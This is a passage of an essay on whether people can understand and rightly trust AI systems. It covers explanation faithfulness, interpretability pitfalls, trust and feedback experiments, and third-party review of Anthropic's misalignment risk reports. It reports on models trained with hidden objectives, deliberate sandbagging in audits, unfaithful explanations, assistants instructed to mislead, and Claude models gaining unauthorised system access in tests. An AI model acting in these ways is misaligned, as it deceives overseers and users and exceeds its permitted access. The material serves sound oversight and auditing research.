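Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask instead how much an explanation reveals. In their view, a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. This is close to what premise 3 requires of a loan officer, but in their experiments five other language models, rather than people, made the predictions.

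For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its judgment. The predictors see the patient's details and the judgment, then guess how the model will judge a second patient who differs in one or two respects. They guess once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the fraction by which the explanation reduces their error rate. If they are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the score is 30%.

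Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations were also more useful than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. A model doesn't have to observe itself to do well on this test, because the same learned associations could shape both its answer and its explanation. The results therefore need not conflict with *From Plausible to Actionable*, which says such explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection.

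Most of the error remained even with the explanations, and between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, although a reader who believed the stated principle would have confidently predicted that it wouldn't.

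On questions about people's income, however, misleading explanations were more common when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the explanations mislead mainly because the models have trouble describing how they use the most relevant information, rather than because they are hiding bias.

This test can detect useful explanations as well as bad ones, but it does not fully solve the problem that Lakkaraju and Bastani identified. Mayne and colleagues took their pairs from real data. If two features nearly always change together in that data, few pairs can show which one the model uses, and an explanation that names the wrong feature would predict almost as well as a true one.

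### Stories about a model's components

Researchers who look inside a model because written explanations can be unfaithful still have to interpret what they find. They can be as quick to invent a story as the data scientists in Kaur's experiment.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model made up of many small units called neurons. Each neuron responds more strongly to some sentences than to others. Researchers often interpret a neuron by collecting the sentences that activate it most and looking for a common theme. Many of BERT's neurons had an obvious theme, but it could change when the sentences came from a different collection of texts. For example, a neuron might seem to detect sport in an encyclopedia but questions in a set of reviews. Someone who looked only at the encyclopedia would have no reason to doubt that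 the neuron detected sport.

A survey, *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), lists the three causes that Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed. Each collection of texts covers only a narrow range of possible sentences. BERT represents similar sentences by similar numbers, so the sentences at the top of a neuron's list tend to resemble one another whatever the neuron does. And people make mistakes when they label the themes. Bolukbasi and colleagues advise researchers to repeat the experiments on several collections of text. This is a form of prediction on new inputs, and it works best if researchers write down what they think the neuron does before they see the new sentences.

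Another safeguard is to intervene on the model. If a component does what researchers think it does, removing or changing it should alter the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Tripathy and Buckmann did something like this when they reversed mortgage decisions by injecting a racial difference into a model's middle layers. An intervention can show that a component matters, which a list of sentences cannot. But almost any damage to a model will change some of its answers, so researchers also need to know what a random change would have done.

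Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, show how much these comparisons matter. They studied a model that examined computer code for security flaws and wrote out its reasoning. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from the model's internal activity whether its reasoning included certain steps, such as identifying a flaw. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These scores don't establish that the written steps reflected the model's real computation, because classifiers given only the text did about as well. The researchers had recorded the internal activity while the model reread its own reasoning, so the probes may have detected only what it was reading.

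They then removed the pattern of activity that one probe had picked out, and the model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases. When they instead removed each of five random patterns, the verdict changed in between 5 and 11 cases. The chosen pattern had a larger effect than any of the random ones, but only by a modest margin. Without that comparison, the result would have seemed much stronger evidence that the pattern mattered.

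In another experiment, Li and colleagues used seven methods to look for the part of a model that made it follow an authority's hint. None of them found a compact mechanism, which shows that an honest search inside a model can end without an explanation. The result doesn't show that the model's reasoning was unfaithful, because the computation may have been spread across the network, or the methods may have missed it.

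### Blind audits

Testing against random baselines and on new inputs makes it harder to believe a false explanation, but researchers still choose which component to study, which tests to run and when to stop looking. They also usually know what they hope to find. Blind audits address this by having one group plant a flaw in a model and another group look for it without knowing what it is. The auditors' interpretation can then be shown to be clearly wrong, which rarely happens when researchers interpret a neuron that nobody designed.

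In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and gave it to four teams of auditors. Three teams found the aim. The fourth, which could use the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not. The successful teams had studied the model's behaviour and training data as well as its internals, so their success does not show how much the work on internals contributed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) examines another kind of planted flaw, deliberate underperformance in tests.

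Blind audits correct for bias from what researchers hope to find better than the other safeguards, because they test the whole investigation, including the investigators' judgment. They are less informative about flaws that nobody planted. Wen and colleagues tried a probing method that had scored 99.3% at detecting a deliberately planted flaw in another model, but it did no better than chance on the misleading answers that had emerged from their own training. A planted flaw may leave a clearer trace than one that develops by accident.

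Auditors who know a model has a flaw also have a reason to keep looking until they find something. In ordinary use, a model may have no hidden aim, and an investigator with the same habits could still produce a convincing account of one. To measure that risk, organisers can include some models without a planted flaw and count how often auditors report one anyway.

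## How understanding is gained, kept and lost over time

An explanation that is faithful now can be out of date a month later, so Premise 5 requires sustained understanding. This is a mental model that still predicts what the system will do after long practice, after updates, and after the lender starts using the system for new kinds of loan.

### How trust rises and falls

In an experiment John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992, people ran a simulated juice pasteurisation plant. They could control the pumps and heater by hand or leave them to automatic controllers, and they repeatedly rated their trust in the system. When a pump developed a fault, trust fell, and it recovered only gradually after the pump was working again. To predict a person's trust at a given moment, Lee and Moray needed to know both the plant's recent performance and the person's earlier trust. Trust could partly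 recover even while a fault persisted, as people learned to work around it. Lee and See later wrote in a review that a large but constant error can reduce trust less than a small, erratic one, because people can include a constant error in their mental model and plan for it.

Seeing mistakes can also make people give up on a system that performs better than they do. In a 2015 study, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people make forecasts, such as how well business students would do on their course. Compared with people who had not seen a statistical model's forecasts, those who had seen them, including the mistakes, were less willing to bet on the model, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster.

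Most users of a good system soon see it make a mistake. A model that is right 80% of the time makes at least one mistake in its first five answers about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Someone who stops using a system at its first mistake will therefore give up most of the good ones and learn nothing more about them. Lucky starts are also common. A model that is right only 60% of the time gets its first three answers right in about 22% of cases.

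First impressions of this kind can last. Mahsan Nourani and colleagues (2022) studied people using an AI that recognised activities in videos and explained its answers to some users. People who first saw its strengths relied on it too much and made more errors. Those who first saw its weaknesses made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do.

People's impressions of a system can change even when the system doesn't. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people corrected a system that detected objects in images. They thought it was getting worse, though its accuracy stayed constant. Those who redrew the boxes around objects also rated it as less accurate than did those who only marked its answers as right or wrong. When Honeycutt and colleagues repeated the experiment with a system that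 sorted texts by topic, people thought it was getting better, though its accuracy was constant too. So people's experience with a system is not enough to keep their mental model of it accurate.

### Learning without the right answers

People learn more from experience with an AI when they find out whether its answers were right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked psychology students 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability. The students then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time with some students and for the wrong answer every time with others.

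The largest of the four experiments had 420 participants. On the fifth question, which the student had already answered correctly with 95% confidence on average, the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Some students, chosen at random, learned the correct answer after each question. The table shows how many of the students who talked to the assistant gave up their correct answer to the fifth question.

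| The assistant's first four answers | With outcome feedback | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance, so four conversations with an assistant that was always wrong did not clearly make students more cautious. With feedback, students quickly learned how reliable the assistant had been, but four right answers gave no warning that the fifth might be wrong. Students who had seen four right answers had the best reason to trust the assistant, and they were the most likely to be misled by it.

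Students without feedback did notice some falsehoods when they felt sure of their own answers. In their first conversations in two smaller experiments, when the assistant disagreed with them on such questions, it persuaded 84% of them if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. When they felt unsure, they resisted false arguments no better than true ones. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly consult language models about things they do not already know.

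Feedback also left students unsure why the assistant was wrong. Those who learned that it was always wrong thought it about equally likely that it was making honest errors and that someone had instructed it to mislead them. This matters because an assistant that is bad at physics may be excellent at history, whereas one instructed to mislead could be wrong about anything.

Another experiment without feedback, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), also found that people on the whole did not learn from repeated AI recommendations.

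### Whether explanations need feedback to work

If people learn about an AI mainly from outcomes, explanations might help them most when they also see whether the AI was right. An explanation that lists the features behind the AI's answer could then show them which features tend to accompany mistakes. Julian Berger and colleagues looked for this effect in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They reanalysed the 74 studies in Vaccaro's meta-analysis and recorded which ones gave outcome feedback. Positive synergy again means that the human and the AI together do better than either alone.

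| Results reanalysed by Berger and colleagues | Synergy in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All results with feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| All results without feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

When AI advice came with explanations, the estimated difference between feedback and no feedback was 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). Feedback made no clear difference without explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations increase synergy mainly when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is.

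This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none compared people who received it with people who did not. The estimate for explanations with feedback rests on 24 of the 370 results, and its interval includes zero. Studies that gave feedback may also have differed from the rest in other ways. The effects pointed in the same direction when the researchers adjusted for each factor in the original meta-analysis, but they say that only experiments can settle the question.

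Some of the positive result may also reflect the choice of cases and not anything the explanations taught. Three of the tasks with both feedback and explanations come from Bansal's experiments with reviews and law school questions. In those experiments, people beat the AI just as well without the explanations. People and the AI were also about equally accurate to begin with, which makes synergy easier to achieve.

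The reanalysis provides even less evidence on whether understanding lasts. Of the 370 results, 332 came from experiments with a single session, and none came from people doing their ordinary work. Only three of the ten studies with feedback examined how people's use of the AI changed from case to case. An average over all cases can hide learning because it mixes people's first attempts with their last ones. The benefit of feedback could therefore be larger than these figures suggest.

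Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, randomly varied both feedback and explanations. Across two experiments, 1,511 people predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Some saw a chart of what mattered most to the model in general, some saw a chart for the particular couple, and some saw no chart. Three of the six groups also learned the actual outcome after each couple.

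Feedback made people move further towards the AI's predictions, by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. It reduced their errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in one experiment and by a negligible amount in the other. The charts did not reliably reduce errors, with or without feedback. That counts against the combined effect in the reanalysis. However, people saw only ten couples after two practice ones, which gave them little opportunity to learn how a chart relates to mistakes.

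Ahn and colleagues found a reason why people's predictions improved so little. With feedback, people went past the AI's prediction in 21% of cases, up from 8%, and moved away from it in 7%, up from 3%. After the AI's advice had made a prediction worse, people tended to follow it less when judging the next couple. But one couple's decision is weak evidence of how good the AI is. Even if the AI is right that each of ten couples has a 70% chance of a second date, three of them will say no on average. People seem to have treated such cases as evidence of a bad adviser, the same mistake as abandoning a good system after its first error.

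### Showing people a system's record on similar cases

People don't have to collect all this evidence themselves. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told people how an AI performed on particular groups of cases. In tests with 225 participants on fake reviews, satellite images and birds, the descriptions could improve people's decisions by helping them spot the AI's failures and by getting them to rely on it more where it was accurate.

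A system can also produce such descriptions automatically. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, trained a random forest to predict whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. They then trained a decision tree to predict where the forest went wrong. The tree sorted people into groups, and for each new person the screen showed how often the forest had been right about others in the same group, beside its overall accuracy of 80%.

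In one experiment, 272 people each judged 40 cases and learned after each case whether they had been right. Those without an AI got 78.0% right, and those who saw only its predictions got 79.0%. Telling people that the AI was right 80% of the time raised the score only to 79.6%, not significantly better than working alone. People who saw the AI's record on similar cases scored 81.5%, and people who saw its confidence in each prediction scored 82.5%. Both groups did significantly better than people without an AI, but only slightly better than the AI's own 80%.

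The researchers chose the cases so that both displays would be misleading for half of the AI's eight errors. When the record on similar cases was poor, people who saw it had about 45% lower odds of following a wrong prediction than people who saw only the prediction. When the record was good but the prediction was wrong, their odds of following the prediction were about 88% higher. This is to be expected, because a record on similar cases can only warn of errors that resemble earlier ones.

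*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a later article by members of the same team, recommends these records to hospitals and appears to draw on the same experiment. It calls them "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident", but the earlier figures do not support this well. In those cases, people who saw the record made the error more often than people who saw only the prediction. They made it somewhat less often than people who saw the AI's confidence, but that difference could be due to chance.

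The 2026 article also notes that people made better decisions without reporting better understanding. It suggests that people learn when to rely on a system through exposure rather than explanation. The experiment can't show that exposure was the cause, because every group had the same feedback. But it shows that people can use information about where a system fails without feeling that they understand the system, which is roughly the opposite of the illusion of explanatory depth.

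### What people can still do alone

Explanations may also change how well people later do the task without the AI. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, studied 160 people who received correct advice, in some cases with an incorrect explanation. The flawed reasoning people picked up from the incorrect explanations hindered them when they later did the task themselves. A company that monitored only the accuracy of the AI's advice would not have noticed this problem.

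*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that compare the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made. These explanations could improve people's own skills, but they did not solve overreliance. People still did much worse with a bad suggestion from the AI than with no AI at all.

People can also learn from an AI's expressed uncertainty. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. They practised first with the true answers, then with predictions from an AI that was right 94% of the time, and then worked alone. While practising with the AI, one group saw its original probabilities, which were more cautious than its accuracy justified. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were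 usually close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only its verdicts.

The first group's error in matching their certainty to their accuracy fell by about a third, while the other groups' errors hardly changed. All three groups improved slightly, and about equally, at classifying the cells. The first group seem mainly to have learned to be less sure of themselves in general, with little sign that they learned which cells were hard to judge. The most accurate description of the AI's certainty was therefore not the best one to learn from. Nobody tested whether this caution lasted until the next week.

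For skills that people already have, the greater danger is lack of practice. Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an influential article about industrial control rooms. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to step in when it fails. But people lose skills they do not use, and failures tend to happen in unusual conditions, when the operator needs more skill than before. Because operators get less practice as automation improves, Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the most investment in training.

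A 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland suggests that this may already be happening with AI. Doctors at four centres had begun using AI to help them spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

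If the AI caused this, experienced doctors lost a good deal of skill within months. But the study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed over the same period. The doctors may also have searched less carefully when they knew the AI was off. That would be a change of habit more than a loss of ability, though either could lead them to miss adenomas. A randomised trial could separate these possibilities.

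This affects reliance as well as skill. The students in Jones's experiments used what they already knew to catch some of the assistant's falsehoods. A doctor who has become worse at finding adenomas is also less able to notice when the AI has missed one.

### Updates that break a correct mental model

Even people who learn well and practise often can suddenly lose their understanding if the developer changes the system. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will soon be readmitted to hospital. The AI is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes errors on elderly patients.

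Suppose she has 1,000 patients and the old version made 50 errors, all on younger patients. She double-checks the predictions for those patients and catches 80% of the errors, so 10 affect her decisions. The new version makes only 20 errors, but all of them are on elderly patients, whose predictions she does not check. All 20 affect her decisions, twice as many as before, even though the AI makes fewer than half as many errors.

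To test the idea, the researchers built a game in which players decided whether objects were defective. An AI called Marvin made recommendations, and its errors depended on visible features, so it might fail on blue squares, for example. Accepting a right recommendation earned four cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Players could instead work out the answer for certain, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a player who always accepted its recommendations would earn nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn where it failed.

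Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised the accuracy of Marvin, the game's AI, to 85%. If the updated Marvin failed only on small blue squares, players could still safely use what they had learned, and they earned more. Players whose Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right earned less than those whose Marvin had never improved. These players eventually adapted, but only because the game told them the result of every round.

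Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. They calculated it for models trained on 200 examples and then retrained on 5,000. One pair of credit-risk models had a score of 0.66. The second model was better overall at separating good borrowers from bad ones, but it got about a third of the first one's correct decisions wrong.

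Ordinary training minimises a measure of error, *L*, that treats new and old errors alike. The researchers propose minimising *L* + λ*D* instead, where *D* counts only the new version's errors on cases that the old version got right, and the developer chooses the weight λ. In their tests, some extra compatibility with the old version reduced accuracy very little, though a very high level could reduce it a lot.

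Compatibility is valuable only if users have learned something worth preserving. A lender whose staff accept every score has no reason to give up any accuracy for compatibility. Telling people where the new version fails, as Cabrera's descriptions do, is an easier remedy. But someone has to recalculate the records on similar cases after every update, since the old records describe a system people no longer use.

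### When the answers come late or never

In nearly all of these experiments, participants learned the outcome of every case immediately. A loan officer learns outcomes late, and never finds out whether the applicants she refused would have repaid. Suppose a bad loan typically fails after 18 months and the lender replaces its model every six months. By the time the officer learns that a prediction was wrong, the lender will have replaced its model about three times.

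She would also see too few errors to learn much from them. If she sees the outcomes of 200 loans during a model's six months, 20 for each of ten types of borrower, a model that is wrong 5% of the time makes an average of one error per type. One type could easily have three errors and another none by luck, and she could mistake this for a pattern, as the people in Ahn's experiments seem to have done with single couples.

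She can still learn some things quickly. If she guesses the model's decision before she sees it, she finds out within seconds whether her mental model predicted it correctly. Doing this for a few dozen applications after each update would show her where the model's behaviour had changed, but not whether the change was for the better.

The lender can have staff judge old loans, whose outcomes it already knows, with a new model's help, so that they get immediate feedback on the version they are about to use. The lender has to keep these loans out of the model's training data, or the model will look better than it is. Behzad's random forest was right about 90% of the cases in its training data but only 80% of new ones. Old loans also leave out applicants the lender refused, and they can't show how the model will handle conditions that have not occurred before.

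The officer's knowledge of lending lasts longer than her knowledge of any one model. A café with one large customer will still be a risky borrower after the model's next update, and knowing this lets her question a score without knowing how the model produced it. To keep this knowledge, she has to continue assessing some applications herself before she sees the score, which takes time that the lender may have bought the model to save.

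## Relying on other people's understanding of AI

A loan officer who keeps assessing applications herself can catch some of a model's mistakes, but she relies on other people to inspect its training data and test it for hidden aims. Her employer relies on the company that sold it the model, and that company may have built the model on another company's language model. Her reliance can still be justified if someone in this chain understands the system well enough and she has good reason to believe them.

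### Knowing through other people

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that people can rationally believe things without having their own evidence for them. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer without having done the research, and he suspected that he lacked the mathematical ability to follow the evidence for relativity. But he had good reason to believe that other people had good reasons. This kind of reason is about the expert and doesn't strengthen the case for the claim itself, so a chain of people who defer to one another has to end with someone who has the evidence.

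Experts also defer to one another. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors, whose teams examined more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind they were looking for. No author could have done the experiment alone, and many would not have known how the team arrived at a given number. Hardwig thought this meant either that people can know things without having the evidence, or that only the group knows them.

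He also concluded that laypeople who insist on thinking for themselves will often end up with worse beliefs. They can raise objections, but only the experts can judge whether the objections are any good. But he allowed that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to experts who have a stake in the answer, argue in bad faith or cover for their colleagues. Other experts need to worry less about these problems, because they can test the argument itself.

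A developer that vouches for its own product benefits if people believe it. Hardwig's argument also assumes that long study makes an expert's opinion more likely to be right, which may not be true of every question about AI. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes the science of whether people could lose control of AI as nascent, with no settled way to measure whether a system would try to undermine human control. Even someone who knows a lot about AI models can therefore be unable to tell whether a system would do this.

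### Choosing whom to believe

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. For example, a bank's risk manager might have to decide whether to give an AI agent access to customer accounts when the developer says the model is very unlikely to pursue aims of its own and a critic says nobody can know that. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a layperson can use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments of the experts' competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

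The manager may be unable to follow the technical arguments, but she can see whether the developer answers the critic's main objection. Some mistakes are also easy for anyone to understand. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed the AI company Anthropic's February 2026 case about the risk of its models automating research, and found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. But skill in debate is an imperfect sign of expertise, as Goldman recognized. In Costello's experiments, an AI argued persuasively for false conspiracy theories.

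Agreement among experts is weak evidence if they would have agreed whatever the truth was. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe everything he says. Suppose each of three reviewers would miss a serious fault one time in five. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8%. But if they all read only the developer's report, and it omits the fault, they will probably all miss it. The manager should therefore ask what each reviewer looked at. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

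An AI evaluator's competence is harder to establish than a doctor's, because doctors need a licence to practise and AI evaluators have no equivalent. The manager therefore has to go by what other researchers think of them. Partly for this reason, Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, argues that evaluators should publish their evidence and methods. Outside scientists could then tell good evaluators from bad ones, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

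The developer's interests are obvious, but it is less clear how much they should count. In October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a critic by listing safety decisions that had cost the company money, including strong safeguards against biological weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that they were costly but thinks that other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. Evaluators have interests too. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

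Goldman thought that track records could be especially useful, because laypeople can often check a prediction that they could not have made. Anyone can see whether an eclipse arrives when an astronomer said it would. A claim that catastrophe is unlikely is much harder to check. If the chance of a catastrophe in a given year were 1%, there would be a 99% chance of the year passing without one. If it were 10%, there would still be a 90% chance, so a year without a catastrophe hardly helps to tell the two apart.

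The manager can learn more from a developer's smaller claims. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of security tests, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during the tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth. Staff found it after they noticed, while assembling material for METR, that the search had missed some transcripts. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. The manager can reasonably give Anthropic credit for publishing its mistake, while being more cautious the next time it says a search found nothing.

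### Evidence that people can use

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, *A Question of Trust*, that society should aim for well-placed trust, which goes only to the trustworthy, rather than simply for more trust. Disclosure may not help, because an organisation can publish a great deal that its audience cannot understand or check, and some of it may be misleading. People need evidence they can assess and the chance to question whoever provides it.

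In a later talk, O'Neill gave the example of a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. The shop makes itself vulnerable to its customers, which gives them a reason to trust it even if they know nothing about knitting. An AI developer could do something similar by accepting liability for certain failures, or by stating in advance which test result would make it withdraw a model. The bank manager could use either commitment more easily than a long technical report. But a guarantee works best for harms that money can put right, and gives her much less reason for trust when the risk is a catastrophe that would bankrupt the guarantor.

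Nguyen, who described trust as an unquestioning attitude, argues in *Transparency Is Surveillance* that demands for transparency can damage the work they are meant to check. He says experts often have reasons that outsiders cannot follow. Experts who must justify themselves to the public may therefore invent simpler reasons, or may make only the decisions they can justify in simple terms, which is honest but leaves some of their expertise unused.

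A safety researcher who has read thousands of a model's conversations may think something is wrong with it even though it scores well on every published test. If her company has to defend its decisions with test scores, her judgment will have little influence. But the scores may not deserve to override her judgment because, as Cotra points out, it is hard to tell whether a company's training has just taught its models to game the tests.

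Nguyen does not conclude that experts should work in secret, because transparency also exposes corruption and bias. He thinks society has to accept some loss either way. Cotra's proposal avoids part of the problem because it is aimed mainly at outside scientists, who don't need technical evidence simplified. She accepts that evaluators cannot publish everything. Her own team explained its methods in a report on a hacking incident but left out its prompts.

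The researcher's hunch is still hard to publish. One solution is to treat hunches differently depending on what they recommend. A company can let an experienced researcher delay a release without a full justification, though it loses some time. If people who profit from releasing a model feel that it is safe but don't explain why, outsiders have much less reason to accept their hunch.

### METR's review of Anthropic's claim

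In August 2026, Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (2026) that rated the catastrophic risk from misalignment in its models as low. A misaligned model has aims or tendencies that its developers did not intend. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report was 186 pages long, and the company's previous report had rated the same risk "very low".

Anthropic's argument has eight main claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to do harm unnoticed. Two others are that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped detection, and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned in certain ways. The report lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

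Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They had less access than METR had for a 2025 review, when it also interviewed key employees and received written answers to its questions. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked the October review but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, and these changes did not affect their conclusions.

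Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the company's safeguards or its training. This reason could stop applying as soon as Anthropic builds a more capable model, and it is hard to check from outside. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the models covered by the report, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and found them too easy to show the model's limits.

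The reviewers nevertheless called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. A conclusion can be correct even though the argument for it gives people little reason to believe it. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and the methods give a result of "low" in 95% of cases where the risk is low. If they also give that result in 80% of cases where the risk is high, it should reduce the reader's estimate only to about 17%. If they give it in 10% of high-risk cases, the estimate should fall below 3%.

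METR had taken a similar position in its earlier review, which found the miscounted survey answer. It agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but it relied on other evidence and wrote that it would probably have disagreed if Anthropic's report had been its only source.

The public version of the August report left out some examples that the reviewers saw. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers therefore have reason to think less of the monitoring too, though they can't tell how much less, or whether they would have interpreted the examples the same way.

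The company's power to block the review also affects what readers can infer from it. Suppose evaluators write 100 reviews, of which 70 are favourable, and companies block half of the other 30. The public then sees 85 reviews, 82% of them favourable. A favourable review is therefore somewhat less reassuring if the company could have blocked it. Published criticism is as credible as it would be without the veto, because no company would block a review to make itself look worse. So readers can take the reviewers' doubts about monitoring at least as seriously as their agreement about the risk.

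The bank manager should also check whether the claim covers her concern, which is that the agent might misuse or leak account data. Anthropic's argument is mostly about catastrophic harm from the use of models inside the company, which it considers more likely than catastrophic harm from use by customers. Even if Anthropic and METR are both right that the risk of catastrophe was low, the agent could still be a poor choice for her bank.

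METR's access has since improved. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* ("Anthropic gives six METR staff employee-level access"), in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its systems as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risk, but it can redact confidential information. In November METR published the results of a closer investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The evaluators again agreed that the risk had been low, but they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

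METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information that could help other developers. It would have reason to do this whether the evidence was reassuring or alarming, so the redactions alone are not a sign of bad news. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers must therefore trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty, which Cotra hoped they could avoid.

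### What European law asks of whom

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for understanding a system among several parties. The provider develops the system, the deployer uses it professionally, and other people are affected by the result. In credit scoring, these parties could be a software company, a bank and a loan applicant.

| Provision | Who must act | What they must provide |
|---|---|---|
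| Article 13 | Provider | Instructions that tell the deployer how accurate the system is, what its limits are and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people |
| Article 14 | Provider, partly through measures for the deployer to carry out | A system that people can oversee, whose overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it |
| Article 86 | Deployer | An explanation, on request, of the system's role in certain decisions and the main elements of the decision |

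The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The postponement covers Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to systems that the postponed rules classify as high-risk, so applicants may not be able to use it until the new dates either.

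Article 13 requires information that people can use. A provider could, for example, give a bank records like those in Behzad's experiment, showing how often the model is right about each group the bank lends to. The bank would still have to check that its applicants resemble those in the provider's tests.

Article 14 is harder to satisfy in practice. It requires a design that enables overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but being aware of a bias does not remove it. The reminder to verify in Bo's experiment had at best an uncertain benefit. The right to override a model also helps only if the overseer can tell when the model is wrong, and in most of the experiments people were bad at this. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A bank could meet this requirement more convincingly by testing its loan officers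 on old cases that included errors by the model, and giving them enough time to disagree with the model.

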